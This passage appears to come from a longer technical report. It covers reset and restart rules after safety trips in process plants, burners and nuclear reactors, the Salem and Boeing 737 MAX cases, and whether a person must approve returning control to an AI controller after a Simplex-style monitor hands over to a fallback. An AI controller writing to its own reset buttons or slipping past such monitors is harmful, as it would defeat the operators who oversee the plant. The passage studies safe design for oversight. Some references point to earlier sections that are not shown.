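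## Resetting process plants, burners and nuclear reactors

Before resetting a guarded machine, an operator mainly has to check that nobody is in the danger zone. In a process plant, a boiler or a nuclear reactor, the danger after a trip usually lies in the process. Unburned gas may have collected in the firebox, or the fault that raised the pressure may still be present. An operator at a reset button can't see most of this. The rules in these industries therefore rely more on permissives, which block a restart until set conditions are met, and, for nuclear reactors, on a written investigation.

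### The rule for process plants

Safety instrumented systems in chemical plants and refineries follow IEC 61511-1. IEC published the present edition in 2016 and amended it in 2017, and ISA (2018), an American society of automation engineers, adopted the amended text unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1 (2003)* (2009) adopted the first edition as an Indian national standard. Under clause 11.2.7 of the Indian standard, a safety system that has put the process in a safe state "shall remain in the safe state until a reset has been initiated", unless the safety requirements specification, the document that describes what each safety function must do, directs otherwise.

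Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the standard's committee, reads out the current version in a podcast. The only difference from the earlier version is that "the process" must now remain in the safe state. This removes an ambiguity, because a safety controller could hold its own output off while someone opened a hand valve bypassing the closed shutoff valve, and the process would no longer be safe.

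Neither version mentions a person, and a program could also initiate a reset. The requirement for a person comes from the accompanying guidance, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2 (2003)* (2008). It warns that restarting automatically as soon as the trip condition clears may create a hazard, and advises that a restart should normally require a manual action by the operator. Kenexis goes further and tells designers to install a manual reset whenever the specification doesn't mention resets. In practice, manual reset is therefore the default unless the specification calls for something else.

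Suppose the gas pressure rises too high in a fired heater, which burns gas to heat a fluid, and the safety system closes the shutoff valves. If the pressure sensor is downstream of those valves, its reading falls as soon as they close. Without a latch to keep them closed, the valves would reopen, the pressure would rise and they would close again, and each cycle would put more gas into the firebox. Because the trip itself returns the reading to normal, a normal reading is no evidence that anyone has fixed the fault.

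### What the specification must contain

Clause 10.3.1 of the 2003 edition lists what goes into the safety requirements specification, including the safe state for each function, the trip points, any permissives, the requirements for resetting after a shutdown and any special procedures for restarting. The present edition has the list in clause 10.3.2 and, as Kenexis points out, still treats reset and restart as separate items. The item on resets now gives manual, semi-automatic and automatic resets as examples of what a designer might specify.

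Kenexis criticises the standard's requirement to specify resets for each safety function. One function might move two valves that are essential to safety and trigger ten other actions. A single reset button for the whole function would move all twelve devices at once. Engineers therefore usually specify the reset for each valve or pump, so that operators can restore them in the order given in the operating procedure.

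The specification also sets a maximum spurious trip rate, which largely determines how often people will have to reset the plant needlessly. If a plant has 30 safety functions and each is allowed one spurious trip in ten years, operators should expect about three such resets a year. Kenexis considers it sound engineering to set no limit for some functions, presumably those whose needless trips do little harm.

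Owners also want a quick restart, so they may be tempted to build start-up actions into the safety system. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance advises keeping these actions separate from those that prevent the hazard. Adding functions to a safety system makes it harder to show that the system is reliable enough.

The 2003 edition also limits the use of AI in the safety logic. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 2 function may fail at most about once in every hundred times the plant needs it. If designers choose a general-purpose programmable controller for such a function because of its good record elsewhere, a formal assessment must confirm, among other things, that the system does not use artificial intelligence. The controller therefore couldn't use a learned model to decide whether the reset conditions were met. The restriction doesn't apply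 to an AI controller that sends setpoints from the ordinary control system.

### Where to put the latch

A designer can put the latch at the valve or in the safety logic. If the latch is in the logic, the designer also has to decide where the operator will release it.

| Arrangement | How the operator resets it | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch at the valve | Walks to the valve and lifts a handle | Needs no programming, and brings the operator to the equipment | Exposes the operator to the plant; the handle can freeze or someone can prop it up |
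| Latch in the safety logic, with a wired switch | Presses a switch in the field or the control room | The command doesn't depend on the ordinary control system | A plant with many valves needs many switches and cables |
| Latch in the safety logic, with a control-room screen | Presses a button on the screen | One operator can reset valves in order from a safe distance | The command passes through the ordinary control system, and the operator can't see the equipment |

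The latch at the valve is part of a solenoid valve, which turns an electrical signal into the air pressure that moves the main valve. After a trip, the solenoid stays in its tripped position until someone lifts its handle, even if the electrical signal returns. Kenexis reports that some operators have used bent coat hangers to hold the handle up permanently, which prevents the valve from tripping.

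Ice once had the same effect at a chemical plant in Ohio. Freezing rain coated the solenoid valves and locked their handles in place. The storm also cut the power, which stopped the pumps. The safety system, running on backup power, sent every shutdown command at once, but the shutoff valves didn't move. Operators used the ordinary control valves to reach a safe state. The company then removed all its manual reset latches, which were meant to make restarting more deliberate but had disabled the shutdown.

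Another reason to avoid resets in the field is that companies have been moving people away from hazardous equipment since the fatal explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. Some control rooms are now a mile from the plant. According to Kenexis, the most common arrangement today is one button per valve on the control-room screen. For pumps, the control-room operator often resets the logic and a field operator then presses the start button beside the pump. Refineries may run for four to seven years between shutdowns, so few owners pay to automate startup.

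A screen button only releases the latch. If the designer kept the latch itself in the ordinary control system, the tripped state would depend on equipment that gets much less credit for reducing risk under the standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards text limits that credit to less than a tenfold reduction unless the control system meets the standard's own requirements. The designer should also prevent any AI controller that uses the same system from writing to the screen buttons.

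For emergency shutdown, clause 11.2.8 normally requires a manual way, independent of the safety logic, to move the valves to their safe positions, but no such requirement applies to the reset. If the safety controller fails, operators should therefore still be able to stop the plant, but they may have to repair the controller before restarting the plant.

### When a permissive prevents the restart

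A permissive usually isn't met until the measurement that caused the trip has returned to normal. Some measurements can't return to normal while the equipment is stopped. A fired heater needs fluid moving through its tubes, so low flow trips the heater and often stops the pump as well. The permissive then keeps the pump off until the flow is normal, which requires the pump to be running.

Operators could bypass the low-flow trip by hand during the start, but they might forget to remove the bypass. Kenexis recommends an automatic sequence instead. The safety system stops the pump for a set time, between ten seconds and a minute, and then suspends the low-flow trip so that the pump can start. An operator must still press the start button, which also starts a timer. If the flow isn't normal before the time runs out, the pump stops again. Once the flow has stayed normal for five to ten seconds,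 the low-flow trip becomes active again.

The start button also serves as the reset in this sequence, whereas machinery standards require separate actions for the two. The process industry seems to accept this because the danger is a pump running without flow, and the timer limits how long that can last. A combined button would be a poor solution for a machine with people inside it.

### A sample reset entry

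The entry below is for an imaginary heater with a high gas pressure trip. A vent valve between the two shutoff valves releases any gas that leaks past the first.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trip | Gas pressure above 2.0 bar, measured downstream of the shutoff valves |
| Safe state | Both shutoff valves closed and the vent valve open |
| Latch | In the safety controller; it must survive a power cut |
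| Permissives for reset | Supply pressure upstream of the shutoff valves between 0.5 and 1.8 bar for 60 seconds; position switches confirm that both valves are closed |
| Reset command | A button on the control-room screen; the controller ignores a signal that stays on |
| Who may reset | The control-room operator, after a field operator has inspected the heater; the shift supervisor after a second trip within 24 hours |
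| Effect of reset | Releases the latch but moves no valve |
| Restart | A separate start command, which begins the purge and lighting sequence |
| Automatic reset | None |
| Maximum spurious trip rate | One in ten years |

The upstream pressure is the most important detail. The downstream sensor reads low whenever the shutoff valves are closed, so a permissive that used the downstream sensor would be satisfied within seconds of every trip. The upstream sensor can show that the supply regulator is still stuck open. The 60-second condition makes a brief dip in an unstable supply less likely to satisfy the permissive.

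The permissives can't replace the field operator's inspection. For example, if someone had left a burner valve open after the trip, both pressure readings would be normal, and gas would enter the firebox as soon as the shutoff valves opened.

### Burner lockout and the purge

A burner control monitors the flame with a detector. If the flame goes out, the control closes the fuel valves within seconds, because unburned gas can collect and explode. Some small burners may then try once to relight automatically. If the burner does not relight, the control goes into lockout, a tripped state that only a deliberate manual act can end.

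EN 298, the European standard for automatic burner controls, distinguishes between volatile and non-volatile lockouts. A manual reset ends either kind, but a power interruption also ends a volatile lockout, so a brief power cut could start the boiler with nobody there. A non-volatile lockout continues when the power returns. The corresponding US codes are NFPA 85 for large boilers and NFPA 86 for ovens and furnaces.

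The usual precaution before relighting is a purge, in which air or steam sweeps unburned gas out of the firebox. Kenexis describes the order for a fired heater:

1. Confirm that all the fuel valves are closed.
2. Blow air or steam through the firebox for a set time.
3. Bring gas up to the shutoff valves and check that its pressure is above the low-pressure trip.
4. Open the shutoff valves.
5. Open the burner valve, light the burner and check that it is lit.

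On many heaters, the operator presses one start button and a controller carries out all five steps. The operator decides whether to start but cannot skip the purge. Kenexis concedes that some operators do skip the purge when they work through the steps by hand.

Repeated resets are dangerous because each failed attempt to light the burner adds unburned fuel to the firebox. Suppose a firebox holds 2 cubic metres, and a burner with a faulty igniter lets in gas at 20 cubic metres an hour for five seconds before the control stops the attempt. Each attempt adds about 28 litres, or 1.4% of the volume. Natural gas can burn in air once it makes up roughly 5% of the mixture. With no purge, and ignoring any gas that escapes up the flue, three failed attempts leave 4.2% and the fourth raises it to 5.6%. If the igniter works on that attempt, it may ignite the gas throughout the firebox.

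If the fan purges the firebox with four times its volume of air before each new attempt, and the air mixes evenly with the gas, only e⁻⁴, or about 2%, of the gas from the previous attempt remains. The concentration therefore never rises much above 1.4%.

A limit on resets is still useful, because that calculation assumes the purge works. An air damper may be stuck, or a leaking fuel valve may keep adding gas. Oil burners can leave liquid fuel on the firebox floor, where air won't remove it quickly. A burner control might therefore accept five resets in fifteen minutes and refuse the sixth, since by then the operator has good evidence that resetting won't cure the fault. The control should also keep its count through a power cut, so that an operator can't clear it by switching the power off and on.

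A burner's limit applies to manual resets, so it also guards against someone repeatedly pressing the button, whereas York's high-pressure switch limits only automatic restarts.

### Completing a reactor's protective action

A reactor trip, or scram, drops control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. The fuel keeps giving off heat, so other safety systems may have to cool it. IEEE 603, the American standard for safety systems in nuclear plants, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started, even if its trigger clears. An operator must then deliberately return the safety systems to normal.

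Suppose low pressure starts the pumps that inject emergency cooling water. The water raises the pressure, which clears the low-pressure signal. If the pumps stopped then, the protective action would be incomplete, much as the fired heater's valves would reopen because closing them had lowered the pressure. IEEE 603 doesn't require the sensor channels to latch, so their readings may return to normal while the protective action continues.

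The idea is older than that standard. IEEE 279-1971, as quoted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999), included "the initiation and completion of the protective action" in its definition of a protective function. It defined the protection system more narrowly, as everything from the sensors to the input terminals of the device that acts on the signal. The 1983 failure at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey occurred just beyond those terminals.

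### Salem and the post-trip review

On 25 February 1983, the protection system at Salem's Unit 1 sent a trip signal, but both circuit breakers that should have released the control rods failed to open. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, published by What is Nuclear, attributes the failure to binding in the breakers' trip mechanism and wear from improper maintenance. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip. In the worst case, according to the NRC, this could rupture the cooling circuit or damage the emergency cooling valves and lead to a core melt.

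The breakers had also failed three days earlier. The NRC found that the operator had tripped the reactor manually at almost the same time as the automatic trip, so the reactor stopped at about the right time and nobody noticed that the automatic trip hadn't worked. People then restarted the reactor as deliberately as in any manual reset, but this didn't protect the plant because nobody had checked what had stopped the reactor.

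The NRC responded with Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). Its first item is the post-trip review. Before restarting after an unscheduled shutdown, plant staff must fully understand what caused the trip and how the safety equipment responded. An investigator who looked only for the cause of the trip could have missed the Salem fault, because the first trip signal had an ordinary cause, low water level in a steam generator.

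The letter gave owners 120 days to report under oath how far their plants conformed and when they would make any improvements. Owners had to give a safety basis for any item they didn't intend to carry out. The NRC also expected some plants to change their computers or sequence-of-events recorders, which note the time of each signal and switch movement. When a manual and an automatic trip happen almost together, those times can be the only way to tell which one opened the breakers.

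The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), issued the month after the failures, lists post-trip review among the management issues for Salem itself to resolve, along with work-order procedures and maintenance testing. Replacing the breakers alone would not have made the plant less likely to overlook the next failure.

Plants wrote the requirement into their own procedures. Georgia Power's *Reactor Trip Review* (1986), for the Vogtle plant, sorts trips into two classes. A trip is Condition I if the staff know the cause and have corrected it, and all safety-related equipment worked properly. It is Condition II if the cause is unknown or any of that equipment behaved abnormally. The first Salem trip would have been Condition II even with its cause explained, because the breakers behaved abnormally.

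The plant's procedure determines who signs. *Post Trip Review*, from another plant, has a form where the shift supervisor, the control room supervisor and the shift technical advisor, an engineer who advises the operators, record their evaluations. Other forms cover the conditions before the trip, the plant's response and a safety assessment. The staff involved also add their own statements. At the Pilgrim plant, Boston Edison (BECo) required the review before anyone granted permission to restart.

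A nuclear reactor's owner normally makes the final decision to restart it, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may require its own approval after significant performance problems or operating events. NRC procedures then call for a restart checklist and a letter authorising the restart. If earlier orders are in force, the Commission itself or its executive director may have to give the approval.

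This kind of review would also suit an AI controller's fallback trip. The staff would have to establish why the AI controller lost control and, separately, whether the trip and the transfer to the fallback controller worked as designed. Uninterrupted cooling wouldn't prove that they had, because an operator might have switched controllers by hand just before the automatic transfer failed.

### The three industries compared

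Process plants, burners and nuclear reactors differ mainly in how much someone must find out before the restart. A process operator may need only an inspection and satisfied permissives, while a reactor's staff must explain why the reactor tripped.

| | Process plants | Burners | US nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default after a trip | The process stays in its safe state until a reset, normally a manual one | The fuel valves stay closed and the control locks out | The protective action runs to completion, and a deliberate operator action then returns the safety systems to normal |
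| Permissives | Those in the safety requirements specification, such as a supply pressure back in range | Closed fuel valves, a completed purge and sufficient gas pressure | A review that establishes the cause and how the safety equipment responded |
| Who decides | The operator, or whoever the specification names | The operator, within any limit on resets | The plant's owner, after supervisors and technical staff have evaluated the trip |
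| Exceptions | Automatic reset if the specification directs it, for example where staying in the safe state would create a new hazard | One automatic attempt to relight on some burners; a power interruption ends a volatile lockout | The NRC approves the restart after significant problems |

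## The argument for requiring a person

Process operators normally have to reset a safety system by hand because the danger may still be present. After a fallback trip, the plant is already running under another controller, so the case for waiting for a person is less obvious. It depends on five premises:

1. A trip is evidence that the plant or the controller has left the conditions its designers assumed.
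2. Readings that have returned to normal do not show that the cause has gone.
3. A person can learn things that the instruments do not report.
4. Waiting for a person costs less than a wrong return to AI control.
5. The person will in fact check before re-engaging the AI controller.

If a trip has a real cause and normal readings don't rule it out, the AI controller should stay out of service until the cause is known. That alone doesn't require a person, since software might find the cause. The plant needs a person only if people can learn more than the instruments show, the delay is worthwhile, and operators actually look for the cause. The last two premises are empirical questions, which later sections cover. The first three can be tested through reasoning and accident reports.

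### What a trip is evidence of

Designers set trip limits outside the range they expect in normal operation, so a trip suggests that one of their assumptions no longer holds. This matters especially for an AI controller, whose model may be unreliable in conditions missing from its training data. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) examines how operators and AI might share control of a nuclear plant. One limitation it lists is that such AI can't adapt to unforeseen situations without reprogramming or retraining.

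Spurious trips are the obvious objection. If real causes trip a plant r times a year and spurious trips occur s times a year, the share of trips with a real cause is r/(r + s). Suppose real causes trip the plant once in ten years:

| Source of spurious trips | Spurious trips in ten years | Share of trips with a real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, of which two must agree | 0.1 | 91% |
| One sensor | 1 | 50% |
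| An AI controller with one limit set too tight | 120 | Under 1% |

In the last case, an operator who assumed that every trip was spurious would be right more than 99% of the time.

The cause of a spurious trip may also affect the AI controller, even if the plant was never in danger. The sensor that gave the false alarm may also supply the controller's data. Returning control would then leave the controller acting on a false reading.

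This combination occurred on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the left one read about 21° higher than the right. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, describes how the captain's control column shook for most of the flight, falsely warning of a stall. The left sensor triggered this warning and also fed an automatic function that could push the nose down.

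The warning had also been active for about 96 minutes on the previous flight. That captain didn't mention it to the engineer after landing because he thought it was a result of the other instrument problems he was reporting. The warning was false, but it was a sign of a real fault that engineers could have investigated if he had mentioned the warning.

Some triggers clear without leaving a lasting problem. If a network link fails for twenty minutes and recovers, the AI controller loses contact with the plant, but the designers expected such failures and provided the fallback controller for them. The trip is then weak evidence that anything else is wrong. A trip caused by a plant measurement is stronger evidence of a further problem.

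Frequent spurious trips are also a reason to correct the trip itself. When Boeing redesigned the 737 MAX's software, it added a check that compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. FAA (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, explains that Boeing set the permitted difference at 5.5°, which is wide enough to allow normal variation between sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage but narrow enough to catch a false reading before it does harm. In flight tests of the new software, a warning light came on because the two flight computers were using different input data. Boeing changed the software so that the light would come on only as intended.

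### How a fallback controller can hide the cause

In the fired heater described earlier, closing the shutoff valves lowered the gas pressure without repairing anything. A fallback trip can have a similar effect while the plant keeps running, because the fallback controller operates the equipment differently.

Suppose dirt has partly blocked a cooling tower. To save energy, the AI controller runs fewer tower fans than the Sequence of Operations would. With the tower blocked, the pressure in the chillers' condensers climbs for 40 minutes until it reaches the limit for AI control, which is below the chillers' own shutdown limit. The Sequence of Operations takes over, turns on all the fans and brings the pressure back to normal in 20 minutes. If the AI controller then returns automatically and again runs too few fans, it trips 40 minutes later, and the cycle repeats every hour, causing 24 trips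 a day.

The normal readings in this example are accurate, but they show how the plant behaves under the fallback controller, not under the AI controller. The same problem arises if the fault is in the AI controller, such as a model that predicts poorly in humid weather. The fallback controller doesn't use that model, so the plant runs well.

Repeated trips also give the protection more chances to fail. In Goteti's pressure vessel example, the trip failed one time in a hundred when needed. At 24 trips a day, a system with that failure rate would fail about once every four days.

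Each cycle also includes two transfers of control, which can go wrong. Mascherona and colleagues treat an inadequate transfer between machine and operator, in either direction, as a separate hazard. They cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American power plant, where an incomplete change from automatic to manual control of the control rods let the reactor's power rise rapidly within about 40 seconds.

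### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX. According to the FAA, the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the control column feel lighter at high angles of attack than regulations allowed. MCAS corrected this in manual flight with the flaps up. When the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second and by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, so a full activation took about nine seconds.

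The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. But releasing a switch reset MCAS, and if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again. KNKT reports that MCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim. If they reversed only part of the stabiliser's movement, the next activation added to the remainder.

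The flight recorder shows the cycle clearly. The following times are from Flight 610, in Coordinated Universal Time, with the release times worked out from the start and length of each correction:

| MCAS starts | Captain begins to correct | Captain releases the switch | MCAS starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:25:40 | 23:25:46 | 23:25:55, after a second short correction | 23:26:00 |
| 23:26:00 | 23:26:06 | 23:26:12 | 23:26:17 |
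| 23:26:17 | 23:26:20 | 23:26:24 | 23:26:29 |

On a flight in which all 189 people on board died, MCAS acted more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain largely kept up with it, but then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. In less than a minute, the stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, while the limit in certification tests for a short pull with both hands is 75 pounds.

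In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor failed ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The left sensor reached 74.5° while the right one read 15.3°. KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings lists four automatic nose-down commands.

The comparison with a safety trip is loose. MCAS followed fixed rules rather than a learned model, and the pilots, not a safety system, overrode it. It then reactivated by itself. The pilots also had to control the aircraft by hand in the meantime, whereas a chiller plant can run for weeks under its fallback controller.

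MCAS's reset is also hard to classify as human or automatic, because the pilots' own trim commands triggered it. According to KNKT's findings, as reproduced by the aviation site AirInsight, those commands were part of the response expected of a crew. The pilots released the switch because they had finished correcting the trim, not because they had decided that MCAS should act again. This would have satisfied a rule that required only some human action, so the rule has to require an action that the person intends as a reset.

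The same aircraft's previous flight is a closer parallel to manual re-engagement. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, which also disabled MCAS. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, and the nose-down movements returned almost immediately. He disconnected it again and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

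The captain deliberately restored the automatic function while the cause was still present. That attempt went no better than an automatic return would have, but he tried only once, whereas MCAS kept returning on the next flight. Trying again can be a reasonable test if another trip would do little harm. Software can also limit the number of attempts, as York's high-pressure switch does.

### What Boeing changed

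Boeing's redesign dealt with the persisting cause in several ways:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the angle of attack | One sensor | Both sensors, compared with each other |
| What permits another activation | A fall in the measured angle, or the release of a trim switch followed by five seconds | Only a fall in the measured angle to well below the threshold |
| Effect of the pilots' trim switches | They stop MCAS and then reset it | They pause MCAS, which can afterwards use only what remains of its single activation |
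| Sensors more than 5.5° apart for a set time | No effect | MCAS is off for the rest of the flight |
| Limit on total movement | Each activation adds to the last | One activation per high-angle event; MCAS is off for the rest of the flight if the stabiliser moves too far from its starting position |

Limiting MCAS to one activation per event prevents the repeated activations seen in the flight recorder data. If a faulty sensor keeps reading high, the measured angle never falls, so MCAS can't act again. The sensor comparison would probably have prevented even the first activation on Flight 610, because the sensors already differed by 21° during the take-off run.

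After an ordinary activation, Boeing's redesign still lets MCAS become available again without a person restoring it, once the measured angle of attack has fallen far enough. If the sensors disagree, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight, and the aircraft records a fault for maintenance. The pilots can't restore MCAS in that case because they have no way to inspect a sensor on the outside of the aircraft.

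The same software update handles the autopilot differently. In certain modes that don't protect the aircraft's speed, the autopilot now disconnects one second after the stall warning begins. The pilots can't re-engage it until the airspeed has recovered or they have replaced the mode that let it fall with one that protects speed. The designer of a chiller plant could similarly require a changed setting, by allowing re-engagement only after an operator had set a minimum number of tower fans for the AI controller to run.

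A return to normal is poor evidence on its own, but designers can also compare sensors, limit repeated activations and restrict how far the controller can move the equipment. These changes are the best objection to using the second premise to argue for requiring a person. Some researchers go further and prove mathematically that an automatic return is safe under stated assumptions.

Supporters of requiring a person reply that such checks work only for causes the designers have foreseen. After two accidents, Boeing knew what kind of fault to look for, and the aircraft already had a second sensor for comparison. Comparing sensors wouldn't reveal an error that affected both equally. It also wouldn't reveal the blocked cooling tower, because every sensor would be reading correctly. A limit on repeated trips would eventually keep the AI controller out, but someone would still have to find the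 dirt blocking the tower.

### What a person on site can learn

The 737 MAX also shows the difference between a fault that electronics can detect and one that someone has to look for. The aircraft's air data unit detects a broken or shorted wire in an angle-of-attack sensor and stops marking the sensor's readings as valid. If a bird has bent the sensor's vane, or a workshop has calibrated the sensor wrongly, the unit still marks the false readings as valid. The FAA calls these data "valid erroneous". To find such faults before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required a test that uses a fixture to hold the vane at a known angle and compares the reading with that angle.

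A technician in a chiller plant can do the same kind of test by putting a reference thermometer beside a suspect sensor. They may also notice a half-closed valve, a blocked tower or a contractor working on a pump.

A person can investigate something that nobody thought to measure, and can ask other people what they changed that morning. The owner could replace the checks described above with a position switch on the valve, a second thermometer and a pressure sensor across the tower, but would have to know in advance which sensors were worth the expense. Facility managers had to correct Luo and colleagues' list of limits because they knew things about their buildings that the program's designers didn't.

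An on-site inspection can still fail. An engineer replaced the left sensor on Flight 610's aircraft before its previous flight, and the problem was recorded in the log as resolved. The replacement had been out of calibration since an earlier repair. KNKT couldn't establish whether the engineer had done the installation test properly, but it verified that the existing procedure would identify such an error. The third premise is only that a person can find the fault, and the fifth concerns whether people do so in practice.

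### What a remote operator can learn

An operator in a distant control room may see only the measurements that the software uses to decide whether to return control. In that case, a false sensor reading misleads both equally. If the operator is told to press the button when every reading is normal, a program could do that faster and more consistently.

| Cause of the trip | Person on site | Remote operator with the same screen | Automatic check |
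|---|---|---|---|
| A single temperature sensor reads high | Can compare it with a reference thermometer | May notice an implausible trend | Can reject implausible readings |
| Two sensors disagree | Can find out which is wrong | Can see the disagreement | Can detect it and keep the AI controller out |
| Someone left a hand valve half closed | Can see the valve | Can telephone the site and ask | Can detect it only if someone has fitted a suitable sensor |
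| The AI controller predicts badly in unusual weather | Gains little from the visit | Can compare its predictions with the results | Can make the same comparison |

Like a remote operator, the captain on the flight before the accident couldn't inspect the sensor. He compared his display with the first officer's and with the standby instrument, and correctly concluded that his own was wrong. The redesigned software makes a similar comparison automatically for the angle-of-attack sensors. Comparing readings is useful, but it is one of the easiest parts of a person's work to automate.

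A remote operator's screen can also create new problems. Mascherona and colleagues list causes of unsafe transfers, including wrong or missing feedback and displays that present information badly or are blocked from view. In one of their hazardous scenarios, an operator gives control back to the machine while signs that a fallback is needed are still showing. Their list comes from a structured analysis of what could go wrong, so it doesn't show how often operators make this mistake.

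The third premise is therefore a good reason to require an inspection, but it gives only weak support for requiring remote approval. Remote approval is useful if the operator has a separate source of information, such as a camera, the maintenance log or a colleague at the plant. Without one, the owner would do better to let software apply the same conditions, or to leave the fallback controller running until someone can visit.

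### Accountability

Another argument for manual re-engagement is that if a named person restores control, others can later ask that person why. This argument doesn't depend on what the person can find out. Someone who expects to be asked may be more careful, and a written reason gives investigators something to check. An automatic return leaves only a record that certain conditions were met.

The usual objection to requiring a person's approval is that it may assign blame without adding safety. An operator with one screen, little time and a manager who wants the energy savings back can do little more than approve the AI controller's return. If the controller then damages a chiller, the operator's name is in the log, although the fault may lie in a model that the operator couldn't inspect.

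Such blame can be disputed, as it was after the Ethiopian crash. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* describes American investigators' objections to the Ethiopian report, whose errors appeared to place the blame on Boeing and clear the airline and its pilots of any responsibility. FlightGlobal reports that the Americans argued the crew had made little use of electric trim before operating the cutout switches and had not followed the procedures for the warnings they received.

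Examining people's actions can still improve safety. France's accident investigators agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash but argued that analysing the crew's performance could provide lessons beyond MCAS (BEA, 2023). KNKT investigates solely to improve safety and warns readers not to treat its reports as findings of blame or liability. The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a special procedure. Boeing had to change the aircraft as well as the pilots' training.

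Information from the person who restores control is useful only if it reaches others in time. The captain of the flight before Flight 610 returned the cutout switches to normal after landing and didn't tell the engineer he had used them. He did write in an electronic safety report that the trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30 local time, about two hours after Flight 610 had crashed.

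An owner who wants accountability to improve safety should therefore require the person restoring control to record the suspected cause and the checks made, as well as their name. The next shift should see that record before it takes over. The person deciding whether to restore control must also be free to leave the AI controller off without having to justify the lost savings.

Automatic return doesn't remove accountability either. An engineer chose the conditions for it, and a manager may have approved them. Both can be asked to explain their decisions, and they had more time to think than an operator has after a trip. Accountability is a reason to record who made every decision to restore AI control, including decisions made in advance, but it doesn't show that a person must make a new decision after each trip.

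## Automatic return with a safety proof

An engineer who sets the conditions for automatic return in advance can sometimes support them with a mathematical proof. The proof shows that another part of the system can always take control away from the AI controller in time, so a mistaken return does no harm. It doesn't show that the AI controller is trustworthy. If the proof holds, nobody has to find the cause of a trip before the AI controller resumes, which removes most of the argument for requiring a person to re-engage it.

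These proofs concern the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the plant most of the time. It can be an AI controller because nobody has to verify it. Engineers instead verify a simpler fallback controller that can keep the plant safe, and a monitor that switches between the two. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, report that early Simplex systems disabled the advanced controller after a switch until someone re-enabled it by hand. They designed an automatic return for advanced controllers that are neural networks.

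Aircraft already use a similar design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a system on F-16 fighters that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot is the unverified controller in this case. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up. It is designed to end such a manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, whatever the pilot's condition, and it could act again if the aircraft dived again.

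### States from which the fallback controller can recover

A plant can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to act before the plant crosses a limit.

It has to know the recoverable region, R. This is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the plant never leaves while the fallback controller runs it. Let f(s, a) be the state one step after the plant takes action a in state s. The forward switching condition, FSC, tells the monitor when to hand control to the fallback controller, and it must satisfy this rule:

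if f(s, a) is outside R, then FSC(s, a) is true

The monitor checks each action before the plant carries it out, so an action that would leave R never takes effect. The condition may also reject some harmless actions, which reduces performance but not safety.

Suppose a rover is heading straight for an obstacle at 2 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 2 m. Handing over at 2 m would be too late, because in the worst case the AI controller accelerates fully for one more step. In that step the rover would travel 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s, from which it needs 2.205 m to stop. The monitor must therefore hand over at about 2.41 m, which is 0.41 m more than the original stopping distance.

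### When the monitor may return control

The monitor also needs a reverse switching condition (RSC) for returning control to the AI controller. Phan and colleagues require that the RSC be true only in states where the forward condition is false. Otherwise, the AI controller's first action after regaining control could be one the monitor should have blocked.

The simplest rule that meets this requirement is to return control as soon as the forward condition becomes false. The table applies it to the rover, assuming that the monitor hands over at 2.40 m and that the AI controller accelerates whenever it has control:

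| Time | Speed | Distance to obstacle | Distance at which the monitor must hand over | Controller for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 2.0 m/s | 2.40 m | 2.41 m | Fallback controller, which brakes |
| 0.1 s | 1.9 m/s | 2.205 m | 2.195 m | AI controller, which accelerates |
| 0.2 s | 2.0 m/s | 2.01 m | 2.41 m | Fallback controller, which brakes until the rover stops |
| 2.2 s | 0 m/s | 0.01 m | 0.01 m | |

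The rover doesn't hit the obstacle, but it stops 1 cm away. If the fallback controller had kept control after the first switch, the rover would have stopped 40 cm away.

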